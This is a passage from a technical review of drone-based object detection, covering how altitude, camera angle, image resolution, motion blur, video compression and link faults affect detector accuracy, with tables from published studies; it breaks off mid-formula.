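Sorting images by both altitude and camera angle removes some of the confounding. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* introduced CODrone, a dataset of 10,004 images taken by one model of drone at three altitudes and two depression angles, 30 degrees (oblique) and 90 degrees (straight down). Each of the six combinations has about 1,000 to 2,300 images. The table gives the median AP50 of the 22 detectors tested.

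| Depression angle | 30 m | 60 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 39.0 | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| 90° | 42.8 | 46.0 | 44.0 |

In oblique images, all 22 detectors scored lower at 100 m than at 30 m, and the median detector kept 85% of its 30 m score. In images taken straight down, 14 of the 22 scored higher at 100 m, and 19 did on the stricter AP75 metric. The paper's summary that performance generally falls with altitude, especially on AP75, therefore holds only for the oblique images.

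Oblique images seem to score lower because objects hide one another and because objects near the top of the frame are very distant. The number of pixels on target does not explain the difference. By the earlier formulas for tilted cameras, the centre of an oblique image from 30 m samples the ground as finely as a vertical image from 60 m in one direction and one from 120 m in the other. A vertical image from 100 m puts fewer pixels on the same patch of ground, yet its median score is 5 points higher.

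The ranking of angles is the opposite of UAVDT's, where bird's-eye views scored lowest. Unlike UAVDT, CODrone has many overhead training images, so UAVDT's low score is probably due in large part to having few of them. Other confounders remain in CODrone. Its groups may differ in location and object mix, and it has little more than half as many vertical images from 30 m as from 60 m.

### Detectors with altitude- and angle-specific parts

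Wu and colleagues discard the flight data after training, but Kiefer and colleagues also use them during the flight. They first train an ordinary detector on all the images and freeze its early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. They then copy the later layers once for each altitude band or range of angles, and train each copy only on images from its own range. In flight, the reading from the altimeter or camera mount determines which copy runs. Only one runs at a time, so the detector is as fast as the original.

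On UAVDT, with the same type of network, angle-specific layers raised overall AP from 45.6 to 48.6, compared with 47.9 for nuisance disentanglement. On bird's-eye views, the ordinary detector scored 27.1, disentanglement 28.8 and angle-specific layers 31.6. These results favour using the flight data over removing their effects from the image features, at least when the drone can supply the data reliably.

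Altitude-specific layers still need enough training images. With these layers, a stronger detector improved on UAVDT's low and medium altitudes but stayed at 24.1 on high ones. Kiefer and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the shortage of high-altitude training images. On VisDrone, the same approach raised the high-altitude score from 36.0 to 37.5, whereas training a separate network for each altitude band lowered it to 35.5, probably because the high-altitude network overfitted its few images.

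On PeopleOnGrass, a small collection by the same team with exact altitudes from 4 to 103 m, narrower altitude bands raised AP50 from 82.0 with one set of layers to 86.2 with three and 87.9 with six. On SeaDronesSee, angle-specific layers raised the average score over the five angle groups by 3.1 points, while altitude-specific layers raised the average over the five altitude groups by 0.8 points.

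### Rescaling and tiling

A simpler remedy changes the image instead of the network. If the training images have a known GSD, software can resize each new image by the factor

s = GSD of the new image / GSD of the training images,

so that vehicles return to their familiar size in pixels. Suppose a detector was trained on images from the thermal camera of the earlier examples at 100 m, where a 7 m vehicle spans 76 pixels. At 50 m the vehicle spans 152 pixels, and halving the image restores the familiar size. At 200 m it spans 38, and doubling the image restores the size but not the missing detail. Rescaling therefore treats training mismatch and leaves information loss as it was. A single factor also cannot correct an oblique image, in which the GSD varies from top to bottom.

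Ahmed and Pizarro combined rescaling with tiling to find people at sea. Their formula gives the image width in pixels that a search needs:

p = 2h × tan(φ/2) × √(rec/obj),

where h is the altitude, φ is the camera's field of view, obj is the area of the target and rec is the number of pixels needed to recognise it. The first part, 2h × tan(φ/2), is the width of the ground in view when the camera points straight down. For a person of 0.48 square metres and a minimum of 80 pixels, the coarsest acceptable GSD is 7.7 cm. A camera with a 65-degree field of view then needs an image 164 pixels wide at 10 m and 986 at 60 m. At 250 m it needs 4,112, more than the 3,840 that the quadcopter's camera records.

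The software shrinks each image to roughly the required width and cuts it into overlapping 640-pixel tiles. At low altitude one tile may be enough, which saves time. Ahmed and Pizarro tested the method on SeaDronesSee with a small detector, YOLOv5s. The table shows the more accurate of their two versions.

| Method | AP | AP50 | AP50, small objects | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk to 640 pixels | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 7.0 |
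| Full-size image in tiles | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Rescaled by altitude, then tiled | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Altitude-aware tiling ran about three times as fast as ordinary tiling but had a lower overall score. Its apparent lead on small objects is doubtful because the size groups depend on pixel counts. Rescaling moved many objects from the medium group to the small group, so the small-object scores do not cover the same objects.

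### Estimating GSD without flight data

Flight data are not always available. The later version of SeaDronesSee has 3,172 images without a recorded altitude, and Ahmed and Pizarro had to estimate their height from the apparent size of familiar boats. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *VehAnchor*, automated the same idea with cars. Their program detects small vehicles, finds the most common length in pixels, P, and calculates

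GSD = 5.045 m / P.

The figure of 5.045 m is the most common vehicle length in the training images of the overhead dataset DOTA.

On 306 test images from DOTA, the median error was 6.9 percent, which is small enough for rescaling. The program gave no estimate for another third of the images because it found no vehicles in them. Changing the reference vehicle length by about half a metre, roughly the difference between typical European or North American cars and those in the training images, raised the median error to nearly 11 percent. Tilting the camera 20 degrees from vertical adds a bias of about 6 percent.

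The method is least accurate on coarse images, where a wrong scale also harms detection most. It has to find vehicles before it knows how large they should appear, and at a GSD above 0.7 m its median error was 67 percent. Chen and colleagues added a check that assigns low confidence whenever the most common length is below about 17 pixels. The check flagged 35 of the 51 images with large errors.

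## Experiments that lower resolution or add motion blur

In drone footage, altitude and camera angle vary together with location, lighting and object type. Researchers can avoid this confounding by degrading one set of labelled images by computer, so that every version shows the same targets on the same ground. They make the images coarser, blurrier or noisier and measure how far a detector's score falls.

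When researchers degrade both the training and test images, the drop in recognition performance measures the effect of lost information. When they degrade only the test images, the drop also includes the effect of the mismatch between training and test images.

### Lower resolution in training and testing

In *From Pixels to Planes*, Ciolino and Maddox (2024) looked for the coarsest GSD at which a detector can still find aircraft and identify their types. They used 8,123 overhead images with a nominal GSD of 0.3 m, containing 46,459 labelled aircraft of 120 types. They made six coarser copies of each image, with GSDs from 0.38 to 2.4 m, and trained and tested a YOLOv8s detector at each resolution. The software enlarged the coarse images to the original 640 pixels, so the aircraft stayed the same size in the image and lost only detail.

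They concluded that most aircraft need a GSD of 0.86 m or finer. Scores for aircraft with wingspans below 20 m fell substantially at 1.2 m, while larger types kept fairly high scores on coarser images. A T-38 jet trainer, 14 m long with a 7.7 m wingspan, covers about 47 by 26 pixels at 0.3 m, 16 by 9 at 0.86 m and 12 by 6 at 1.2 m. Most of the added errors were wrong types and missed aircraft. A detector that didn't have to identify aircraft types could probably work with coarser images.

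The figure of 0.86 m is approximate. Ciolino and Maddox tested nothing between 0.86 and 1.2 m, so the drop could begin anywhere in that range. Their images came from web maps at zoom level 19, where a pixel covers 0.3 m at the equator but only 0.23 m at a latitude of 40 degrees. If the 0.86 m figure was not corrected for latitude, the threshold there would be about 0.66 m. They shrank the images by keeping only one pixel from each block. A real sensor with larger pixels would collect light from the whole block, so its images would look somewhat different.

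*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI*, the ship study that retrained its detectors for every setting, also tested blur and noise together. It measured blur by the contrast that survives in the finest pattern the pixels can record, which was 10 percent in the normal setting and 0.5 percent in the most severe. It lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, set at two reference brightness levels, from 100 and 250 to 5 and 10. These are the resulting AP50 scores:

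| Detector | GSD | Normal | Severe blur | Severe noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 1 m | 0.383 | 0.327 | 0.331 | 0.230 |
| YOLOv5s | 2 m | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.166 |
| YOLOX-S | 1 m | 0.336 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.251 |
| YOLOX-S | 2 m | 0.301 | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.168 |
| NanoDet | 1 m | 0.271 | 0.246 | 0.239 | 0.201 |
| NanoDet | 2 m | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.193 | 0.131 |

In five of the six rows, blur and noise together lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. For YOLOv5s at 1 m, blur alone lowered it by 5.6 points, noise alone by 5.2 and both together by 15.3. Moderate noise, with the signal-to-noise ratio cut to a fifth of its normal value, changed the scores at 1 m by only about one point. Two of the three detectors improved slightly, probably by chance.

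### Degrading only the test images

Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of lower resolution in *GEO-Bench-2*, a benchmark for large pretrained models of satellite and aerial images. They trained models at full resolution on five datasets, repeating each training run five times, and then coarsened only the validation and test images with a 14-by-14-pixel filter. Scores tended to fall for every model, but much less on some datasets than on others.

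This experiment cannot show whether the models lacked detail or training on such blurry images. The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret, because a filter of fixed size in pixels removes different amounts of ground detail. The filter spans 2.8 m on the ground in the benchmark's aerial photographs with a GSD of 0.2 m and 42 m in its satellite images with a GSD of 3 m.

In *Image quality and object detection performance*, Bergstrom and Messinger (2024) varied resolution, blur and noise, and compared detectors trained only on high-quality images with detectors fine-tuned on degraded ones. This comparison can separate errors caused by a mismatch between training and test images from errors caused by information lost in the degraded images.

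In *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, a dissertation on classification and detection, Bergstrom (2023) found that networks still have serious trouble with distortions absent from their training images, but perform well on low-quality images when suitably trained. Scores fell fairly smoothly as blur and noise increased, while resolution had relatively little effect under a range of conditions.

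The effect of resolution depends on how many pixels the target has to begin with, so this last finding need not conflict with the aircraft study. Halving the resolution of a target 300 pixels long leaves plenty of detail, while a target 12 pixels long may lose the shape of its wings. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) makes the same distinction for drone images, in which small objects can vanish at low resolution while larger ones usually lose only some features.

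### Image quality for people and for networks

The image quality equation predicts how useful an image is to a human analyst. In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019) tested whether the best camera according to this equation is also the best for a neural network. They took 35,000 satellite images of 35 kinds of site, such as solar farms and road bridges, and simulated how a smaller camera at an altitude of 500 km would have recorded them. They varied the focal length from 0.1 to 1 m and the lens diameter from 5 to 7.5 cm, and trained and tested networks separately for each simulated camera.

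A longer focal length makes the GSD finer, here from 30 m down to 3 m, but it also spreads the same light over more pixels and so makes the image noisier. The best compromise lies somewhere in between. Jaffe and colleagues described it by a ratio called optical Q,

Q = λf / (Dp),

where λ is the wavelength of the light, f is the focal length, D is the lens diameter and p is the pixel pitch. Q compares the blur from the lens with the spacing of the pixels.

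| Measure | Q at its highest value |
|---|---|
| Image quality equation, version 5 | 0.840 |
| Network trained only on ordinary photographs | 0.834 |
| Network fine-tuned on the simulated satellite images | 0.481 |

For a given lens diameter and detector, Q is proportional to focal length, and GSD is inversely proportional to it. The fine-tuned network therefore did best with a GSD about 1.75 times as coarse as the equation's optimum. Apparently the network gained more from the extra light than it lost through coarser sampling.

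The network trained only on ordinary photographs had nearly the same optimum as the equation, but it was poor at retrieving images of the same kind of site. Its average precision was about 0.045, compared with 0.206 to 0.263 for the fine-tuned network and about 0.03 for a random ordering.

This result has two limits. Version 5 of the equation assumes a Q between 1 and 2, and most of the experiment was below that range. The best focal length also depended on the object. It was 0.3 m for swimming pools, which a network can recognise by their colour, and 0.8 m for solar farms, which have a fine grid pattern. A vehicle recogniser that relies on small shapes might also need a longer focal length than the average.

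Naeem, Vilt and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantifying image quality attributes for training and testing of machine learning methods* that earlier studies found at best a weak relationship between machine performance and NIIRS, the analysts' rating scale. Their own study measured colour diversity, edge density and texture instead. Two standard machine-learning programs generally did better on test sets with lower values of all three, and training on more complex images seemed to make the models more resilient. However, these measures depend on the scene as well as the sensor, since a sharp picture of a crowded harbour has many more edges than a sharp picture of open sea.

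Bergstrom's results are more favourable to the equation, because he found that its mathematical form can predict how well networks perform on degraded images. However, an older version of the equation sometimes described the effect of blur better, and simpler formulas generally worked at least as well. The most likely explanation for the different findings is that the same properties matter to people and networks but in different proportions. If so, an engineer could keep the form of the equation but would have to refit its coefficients to a particular detector's scores.

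Venkatarama built an image quality measure directly from machine failures, using LIVE-RoadImpairs, a set of road images with real faults such as lens flare, motion blur and wrong exposure. The measure predicts how often object detectors fail, without needing a perfect version of each image for comparison.

### Super-resolution

Super-resolution software enlarges an image and adds finer detail, usually with a network trained on pairs of coarse and sharp images. It can make targets look more like those in a detector's training images by enlarging them and making their edges crisper. This may explain why detectors in earlier work cited by Weir and colleagues found small cars better in artificially sharpened images.

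However, super-resolution of a single image does not restore missing detail. If two types of aircraft look identical at a GSD of 2.4 m, the software can only draw whichever its training images make more likely. A recogniser may then name that type with unjustified confidence. Ciolino and Maddox suggest super-resolution as a partial remedy for coarse images but did not test it. A fair test would compare it with a detector retrained on the coarse images, since retraining also removes the mismatch between training and test images.

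Several frames of the same target can together contain more detail than one. The camera moves slightly between frames, so each frame samples the target at different points. Software that aligns the frames to within a fraction of a pixel can combine these samples into a finer image. This can recover detail that fell between the pixels, but very little of the detail that the lens blurred away. Alignment is harder when the target also moves.

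### How a small drone blurs its images

For a camera that points straight down, forward flight and rotation smear the image by

forward smear = v × t / GSD

rotational smear = ω × t × f / p,

both in pixels. Here v is the speed, t is the exposure time, ω is the rate of pitch or roll in radians per second, f is the focal length and p is the pixel pitch.

At 100 m, the visible camera of the earlier examples has a GSD of 2.7 cm. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 10 cm during an exposure of 1/200 s, which smears the image over about 4 pixels. A rotation of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) adds a smear of about 9 pixels.

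Flying higher reduces the smear from forward motion but not the smear from rotation. At 400 m, rotation still smears the image by 9 pixels, but a 7 m vehicle spans 64 pixels instead of 257, so the smear increases from 4 to 14 percent of the vehicle's length.

At the same rate, rotation about the camera's line of sight leaves the centre of the image sharp but smears targets at the left and right edges by about 7 pixels, so no single correction can sharpen the whole frame.

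A gimbal, a motorised mount that turns the camera against the drone's rotation, removes much of this blur. If it cancels 95 percent of the rotation in the example, the smear falls from 9 pixels to about half a pixel. A gimbal does not normally cancel forward motion, and its motors have a limited range and speed. *Mini-Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Based Remote Sensing* (2018) notes that small, light drones resist wind poorly, so the sensor's position is unstable.

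Vibration from the propellers can be too fast for the gimbal to correct. If it tilts the camera by 0.5 milliradians each way, 100 times a second, an exposure of 1/200 s lasts half a cycle and smears the image by 2 to 4 pixels, depending on when the exposure begins. Consecutive video frames can therefore differ in sharpness even in steady flight.

Many small cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another, so movement during the recording slants or twists objects in the image. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to record its 3,667 rows while rotating sideways at 0.5 radians per second, the scene shifts by 37 pixels between the first row and the last, but a vehicle 257 rows high slants by less than 3 pixels. Blur would probably harm recognition of a single vehicle more than this slant would.

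Rolling shutter matters more when software has to align frames or work out positions on the ground. *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* shows that accounting for the shutter can improve three-dimensional reconstruction from a moving camera. The slant in rolling-shutter images depends on how long the camera takes to record all its rows, so a shorter exposure does not reduce it. A global shutter removes the slant by exposing every row at once.

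### Training on blurred images

In *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery*, Kiran, Danda and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on blur helps networks mark weeds, standing water and other features in aerial images of farmland. The blur simulated random movement along and around all three axes. They scored the networks by the intersection over union of the marked and true areas, averaged over the classes.

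Kiran and colleagues tested an ordinary network and a modified one. The ordinary network sets negative feature values to zero, which can erase weak signals from blurred objects. The modified network adds a second signal based on how each value ranks within the image, so a weak feature can still contribute if it stands out from its surroundings.

| Blur level | Ordinary, sharp training | Ordinary, blur training | Rank-based, sharp training | Rank-based, blur training |
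|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.359 | 0.418 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.321 | 0.350 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.288 | 0.194 | 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.204 | 0.191 | 0.244 |

At level 3, blur lowered the ordinary network's score by 0.230, and blur training recovered 0.162 (70 percent) of that loss. Most of the loss therefore came from training mismatch. At level 4, blur training recovered only 37 percent of the loss, which suggests that information loss had become the larger part. The unrecovered loss is an upper limit on information loss, because the rank-based network with blur training extracted more information from the same images.

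At level 2, the rank-based network without blur training scored 0.350 and the ordinary network with blur training scored 0.321. The rank-based network led partly because it scored higher on sharp images. It kept 84 percent of its sharp-image score at level 2, while the blur-trained ordinary network kept 89 percent. At level 3 they kept 46 and 80 percent respectively, so the change in architecture did not replace blur training.

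The blur levels are less certain. Kiran and colleagues describe level 3 as realistic for a drone flying at 5 to 10 m/s with an exposure of 1/500 s. The drone would move only 1 to 2 cm in that time, far less than a pixel even at a GSD of 10 cm, which is about the finest in the farmland collection. Severe blur would have to come mainly from rotation, so the result depends on how much rotation the simulation assumes.

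The form of the blur also affects performance. At level 3, the ordinary network trained on sharp images averaged 0.269 over eight directions of straight-line blur, compared with 0.126 under the random movements. Tests that use only straight-line blur may therefore make a recogniser look more robust than it is.

### Deblurring

Deblurring software is meant to sharpen the image before it reaches the detector. Hu, Huang and Ishikawa (2026), in *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion*, added artificial blur to VisDrone videos of city streets and ran the same detector on the blurred and restored frames. AP was 21.5 on the blurred frames and between 29.2 and 35.1 after restoration by five methods, with their own method scoring highest.

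Part of its advantage came from combining frames. The detector's AP was 31.0 with information from one earlier frame and 35.1 with eight. It fell to 34.8 with sixteen, perhaps because older frames are harder to align. Processing eight frames took 40 milliseconds, which would limit video to 25 frames per second even before adding the time needed for detection. A small drone's computer might well be slower.

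These results show that deblurring can help an existing detector, but not how much of the lost performance it recovers, because Hu and colleagues give no score for the original sharp frames. They also did not train a detector on blurred frames, which might achieve a similar gain without an extra processing step in flight. No published test has compared the two approaches on the same drone footage with real motion blur.

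Blur also makes the correct label less clear. A car smeared over 9 pixels has no definite edge, so a box copied from the sharp image may not fit its visible outline. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) lists unsuitable labels, unfamiliar blur and the variety of blur types among five possible causes of lost accuracy. Its proposed detector uses labels adjusted for blur and treats different kinds of blur as separate but related tasks.

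### Shorter exposure

A shorter exposure reduces blur during capture instead of correcting it afterward. In the earlier example, reducing the exposure from 1/200 to 1/800 s cuts the forward smear from 4 pixels to 1 and the rotational smear from 9 to about 2. But the sensor receives a quarter of the light. In bright scenes, where random variation in the arriving light causes most of the noise, this halves the signal-to-noise ratio. In dim scenes, the ratio can fall further because the camera's electronics add a fixed amount of noise.

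*DiffPhysCam* (2025), which presents a camera simulator, notes that a photographer can restore brightness by raising the gain, which makes noise more visible, or by opening the lens wider, which reduces the range of distances in focus. The reduced focus range matters little at 100 m with a short lens, but small drone cameras often have a fixed aperture and so can't open the lens wider.

*JOCA* (2025) optimises camera hardware and exposure settings for object detection. The study found that an automatic exposure method that ignored blur set long exposures in dim scenes to reduce noise, and the added blur lowered detection performance. Accounting for blur in the optimisation resulted in shorter exposures with more gain, and larger pixels to collect more light.

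The ship study's results also favour a short exposure in good light, because its detectors tolerated moderate noise well. However, those detectors were trained on equally noisy images, and a detector trained only on clean images could do worse. At dusk, even a shortened exposure may leave both blur and heavy noise, the most damaging combination in that study.

This remedy is less effective for thermal cameras with microbolometer detectors, because their pixels typically take about 10 milliseconds to respond to a change in heat. For the thermal camera from the earlier examples, a rotation of 0.5 radians per second smears the image by about 5 pixels in that time, and a vehicle seen from 400 m is only 19 pixels long. Better stabilisation or a faster, cooled detector would help more than changing the settings.

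A recogniser can also skip the worst frames. *LOVON* (2025), a navigation system for legged robots, measures the fine contrast in each frame and replaces blurred frames with the last good one. Combined with smoothing the detector's confidence over time, this increased the rate of usable frames by 25 percent. The blur came from real movement, but of a walking robot rather than a drone. Repeating a good frame helps a robot keep track of its target but adds no new evidence about what the target is.

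### Artificial and real degradation

Artificial degradation usually changes one property at a time, but replacing a camera can change GSD, blur, noise, colour and processing together. Adding up separately measured losses can therefore give the wrong total, as it would for blur and noise in the ship study. The simulation by Jaffe and colleagues is more realistic in this respect because changing the focal length alters both GSD and noise.

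Another limitation is that the ship study added independent noise to each pixel of satellite images that had already been corrected and sharpened. In an ordinary colour camera, processing after capture spreads noise across neighbouring pixels and smooths some of it away, along with fine detail. The noise a detector encounters in use may therefore differ from the simulated noise it was trained on.

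Labels also tend to be better in these experiments than in practice, because researchers copy them from the sharp originals. A detector can therefore learn from targets that no annotator could have found in the coarse version. A team with only the coarse camera would miss some of those targets or mislabel their type. To check a simulation, researchers could mount the sharp and coarse cameras on the same drone, record the same vehicles at the same moment, and compare the real coarse images with degraded copies of the sharp ones.

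## Experiments with compressed video and limited datalinks

A sharp image can lose detail between the camera and the recogniser. Colour video of 1280 × 720 pixels at 30 frames per second takes about 660 megabits per second (Mbps) before compression, while a small drone's radio link may carry only a few Mbps. An encoder on the drone therefore discards most of the data. A poor link can also lose packets (the pieces in which a network sends data), drop whole frames or, if it is analogue, add noise. Compression and each of these faults damage images differently, so they need separate tests. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test suite for robot navigation, has one module for compression at a fixed bitrate and another for dropped frames.

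### How a codec saves bits

A codec is a method of encoding and decoding video. H.264, which is widely used in surveillance, works in four steps:

1. Prediction: the encoder stores a complete picture, called a keyframe, only now and then. For each block of a later frame, it finds a similar block in a frame it has already encoded, then stores the shift between them and the remaining difference.
2. Transform: it rewrites each block of differences as a sum of fixed patterns, from smooth to fine. A coefficient gives the strength of each pattern.
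3. Quantisation: it divides each coefficient c by a step size Δ and rounds the result. The decoder recovers only Δ × round(c/Δ), so any coefficient smaller than Δ/2 becomes zero.
4. Entropy coding: it gives common values short codes, so long runs of zeros take up very little space.

Only quantisation discards detail, and it removes small, faint targets first. Suppose prediction reproduces the ground in an 8 × 8 block exactly, so the difference contains only a newly arrived target. If the target is 2 × 2 pixels and 10 grey levels brighter than the ground, no coefficient reaches 10. A quantisation step of 24 rounds them all to zero, and the decoded image shows bare ground. An equally bright target that fills the block produces a coefficient of 80 and survives. A 2 × 2 target 50 levels brighter than the ground also survives, at least in part.

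On a link with a fixed bitrate, the encoder must increase the quantization step size when the scene becomes more complex. The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), written for US military test ranges, lists grass, shimmering water, trees and sensor noise among the things that make images harder to compress. The same vehicle may therefore remain visible after compression on a bare road but be lost among bushes. The extra noise from a short exposure can also make compression harder.

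### Tests of steady compression

*Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, a 1980 US Army study for a small remotely piloted aircraft, measured how well human operators detected and recognized military vehicles in video of 256 by 262 picture elements. The uncompressed signal took 3.02 Mbps. Recognition became significantly worse at a compression ratio of 7.5:1 (0.4 Mbps), and detection at 15:1 (0.2 Mbps). These ratios do not apply to modern video. At 8 bits per element and 30 frames per second, the uncompressed signal would have taken 16 Mbps, and 0.4 Mbps would be a ratio of 40:1.

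In *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video* (2005), Kerekes, Vijaya Kumar and Sims, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army, applied H.264 compression to about 50 infrared videos. A missile seeker on a helicopter had recorded the videos as the helicopter approached tanks, personnel carriers and trucks, which grew from 3–5 pixels across to 30–40. The recognisers were correlation filters, templates that produce a sharp peak where they match the image. Kerekes and colleagues built them from the odd-numbered uncompressed frames of a video and tested them on its even-numbered frames, so compression was almost the only difference between training and test images.

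Compression generally did little harm to recognition at quantiser settings up to 15, and often improved it slightly. A setting of 15 reduced one video from 3,932 to 668 kilobits per second (kbps). Recognition fell much further at settings of 25 and 30. The effect also depended on the recogniser, and a bank of seven filters recognised the tank in one video almost perfectly at every setting.

The study also measured how well a linear template could separate targets from background in the compressed images, using the Fisher ratio

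F = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average template scores of the two groups and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. This calculation fits a new template at each compression level, much as retraining would, so a fall in F is closer to a measure of information loss. Most of the curves turned distinctly downward after a setting of 20, or about 13:1.

Hytla, Jackovitz and colleagues (2012), in *Detection and tracking performance with compressed wide area motion imagery*, found a higher limit for a US Air Force tracker, which tolerated JPEG 2000 compression of up to 40:1. At higher ratios it still detected moving objects, but false alarms became the main problem.

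*Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues, 2022) reports both bitrates and scores for a neural network. The team ran a YOLOv5 detector on 50 surveillance videos at five values of H.264's constant rate factor (CRF). A higher CRF means lower quality, and each increase of 6 roughly doubles the quantiser's step size.

| CRF | Average bitrate | F1 |
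|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 Mbps | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 Mbps | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 Mbps | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 Mbps | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 Mbps | 0.76 |

Raising the CRF from 22 to 37 cut the bitrate by 85 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. At higher CRFs, the detector missed larger and larger objects. In frames resized to 544 pixels, 90 percent of the people it missed had a box diagonal below 112 pixels at CRF 22 and below 166 pixels at CRF 47. Bicycles and motorcycles were affected most, perhaps because compression easily destroys their thin outlines. Dark or unevenly lit scenes and fast-moving objects were also difficult. The footage came from sources such as fixed, dashboard and body-worn cameras, so these bitrates may be too low for the smaller targets in drone video.

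*UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (Rudol, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) tested ten off-the-shelf detectors on 69 minutes of drone footage of people, compressed with H.264, H.265 and VP9 at bitrates from 20 Mbps down to 50 kbps. The frames measured 1024 × 576 pixels, and the encoders used their fastest settings, which give poorer quality for the same bitrate. Accuracy held steady at bitrates down to 2.5 Mbps, and in many cases down to 1 Mbps. Below that, it fell rapidly with H.264 and more slowly with VP9. H.265 did best and still worked relatively well at 500 kbps.

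*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for video from road vehicles, where H.265 harmed detection far more than H.264. Encoder settings could explain the disagreement. Rudol and colleagues compared the codecs at the same bitrate, but H.265 can look worse if its settings produce a much smaller stream.

### Lost detail or unfamiliar artefacts?

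Most of these detectors were not trained on heavily compressed video. Their drop in performance therefore reflects both lost detail and a mismatch with the training data, which lacked the block edges and smears that compression adds.

In *Lost in Compression*, Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of lost image detail from that of mismatch between training and test images, using thermal images of roads. They compressed still images with JPEG at six quality levels from 95 down to 5, and tested three detectors before and after retraining at each level. Small objects, including those of up to 20 × 20 pixels, were the most sensitive to compression. At quality 5, retraining raised the overall score by about 76 percent on average, so mismatch caused much of the original loss.

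Retraining helped O'Byrne and colleagues far less, raising F1 by only about 1 percent at CRF 47. Their compressed images made up 9 percent of the enlarged training set and came from several codecs, while Bhowmik and colleagues retrained at the same compression level they tested. The original YOLOv5 training set also included surveillance-style footage, which may already have contained compression artefacts. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the remaining loss came from missing detail. A better test would be to retrain one detector at every bitrate of the same drone video, but no one seems to have published one.

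Training on compressed video is a remedy that adds no processing in flight. A team only has to re-encode its training footage at the bitrates and with the codecs it expects in use. For thermal video, it should also match the colour format of the transmitted video. The Range Commanders Council explains that many versions of H.264 are designed for colour input, so systems often apply a colour palette to infrared images before encoding. A recogniser trained on greyscale images could fail on such video even at a high bitrate.

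### Lost packets and missing frames

A lost packet can damage many frames, because each frame between keyframes depends on earlier ones. A 2.5 Mbps stream with 10,000-bit packets and a keyframe every two seconds sends 500 packets in each two-second group of frames. If the link loses packets independently with probability p, a group arrives intact with probability (1 − p)^500, which is 61 percent when p is 0.1 percent and less than 1 percent when p is 1 percent. With more frequent keyframes, a lost packet would damage fewer frames, but the stream would use more bits.

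Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, streamed ordinary videos over simulated links. Packet loss mainly caused smears and blocks that moved with the picture, while low bandwidth mainly cut off the end of the video. Object tracking worsened once packet loss exceeded 0.1 percent. On a link with 4.77 percent packet loss and 0.57 Mbps of bandwidth, the accuracy of a network that recognizes human actions fell from 69.4 to 23.4 percent. Standard data augmentation, which trains a network on artificially altered images, recovered only about 3 percentage points.

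Missing frames can make scores misleading. Tracking scores rose when the link cut videos short, because the tracker had less time to make errors. Chang and Fu also scored only videos that remained readable, so the results understate the harm to a user who receives no readable video.

Transmission losses did less damage in the drone flights reported in *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026), reducing detection performance only slightly. The system searches for unusual objects in images with many wavelengths. However, a gap of 0.2 seconds could leave a large black region in the image, where the system could not detect anything. Spreading neighbouring image lines over several groups of packets would make such gaps easier to repair but would delay the image.

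### Analogue video and jamming

Many first-person-view drones still use analogue video because it is cheap, light and fast. For *AnalogDepth*, Amorim and Proença (2026) recorded the noise in such video by pointing a fixed drone camera at a plain surface, sometimes with metal objects between the transmitter and receiver. The noise included horizontal bands and flickering brightness, unlike the independent pixel noise that researchers usually add to training images.

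They then trained a depth-estimation network on clean images with added noise and tested it on six indoor flights. Training with recorded noise reduced the error by an average of 25 percent across the flights, compared with the original network. Artificial noise with the same average frequency content as the recordings reduced it by 10 percent, and independent pixel noise gave no improvement. The benefit therefore depended on the exact form of the noise. Recognition may respond differently from depth estimation, since a band of noise across a plain wall can look like a change in depth without hiding an object.

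None of these experiments used a jammer, and there seems to be no published test of target recognition on video from a deliberately jammed link. Jamming could combine several of the faults above, so tests of each fault alone could miss their combined effect. A digital link might first reduce its bitrate, then lose packets and finally stop, while an analogue picture would become noisier.

### Faster links and selective transmission

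A faster link removes the need for heavy compression but restricts where drones can fly. In *SkyHaul*, Sheshadri, Chai and colleagues (2020) sent 4K video through a network of drones with 60 GHz radios. Servers on the ground detected 97 percent of the objects they could recognise, with a two-second delay. Beyond 240 m, however, the radios connected only when they pointed within about 20 degrees of each other, and the network needed extra drones as relays.

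Another remedy is to spend the available bits on the regions that matter. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 1,610 still images from VisDrone. Compressing whole images to about 0.2 bits per pixel lowered AP for objects smaller than 16 × 16 pixels from 8.72 to 4.58. Sending only the regions where an onboard detector was at least 25 percent confident left out 41.5 percent of these tiny objects.

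Their method gives each region i an expected value Uᵢ, the sum of the estimated probabilities that the onboard detections in it are correct. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

w × Uᵢ − λ × cᵢ,

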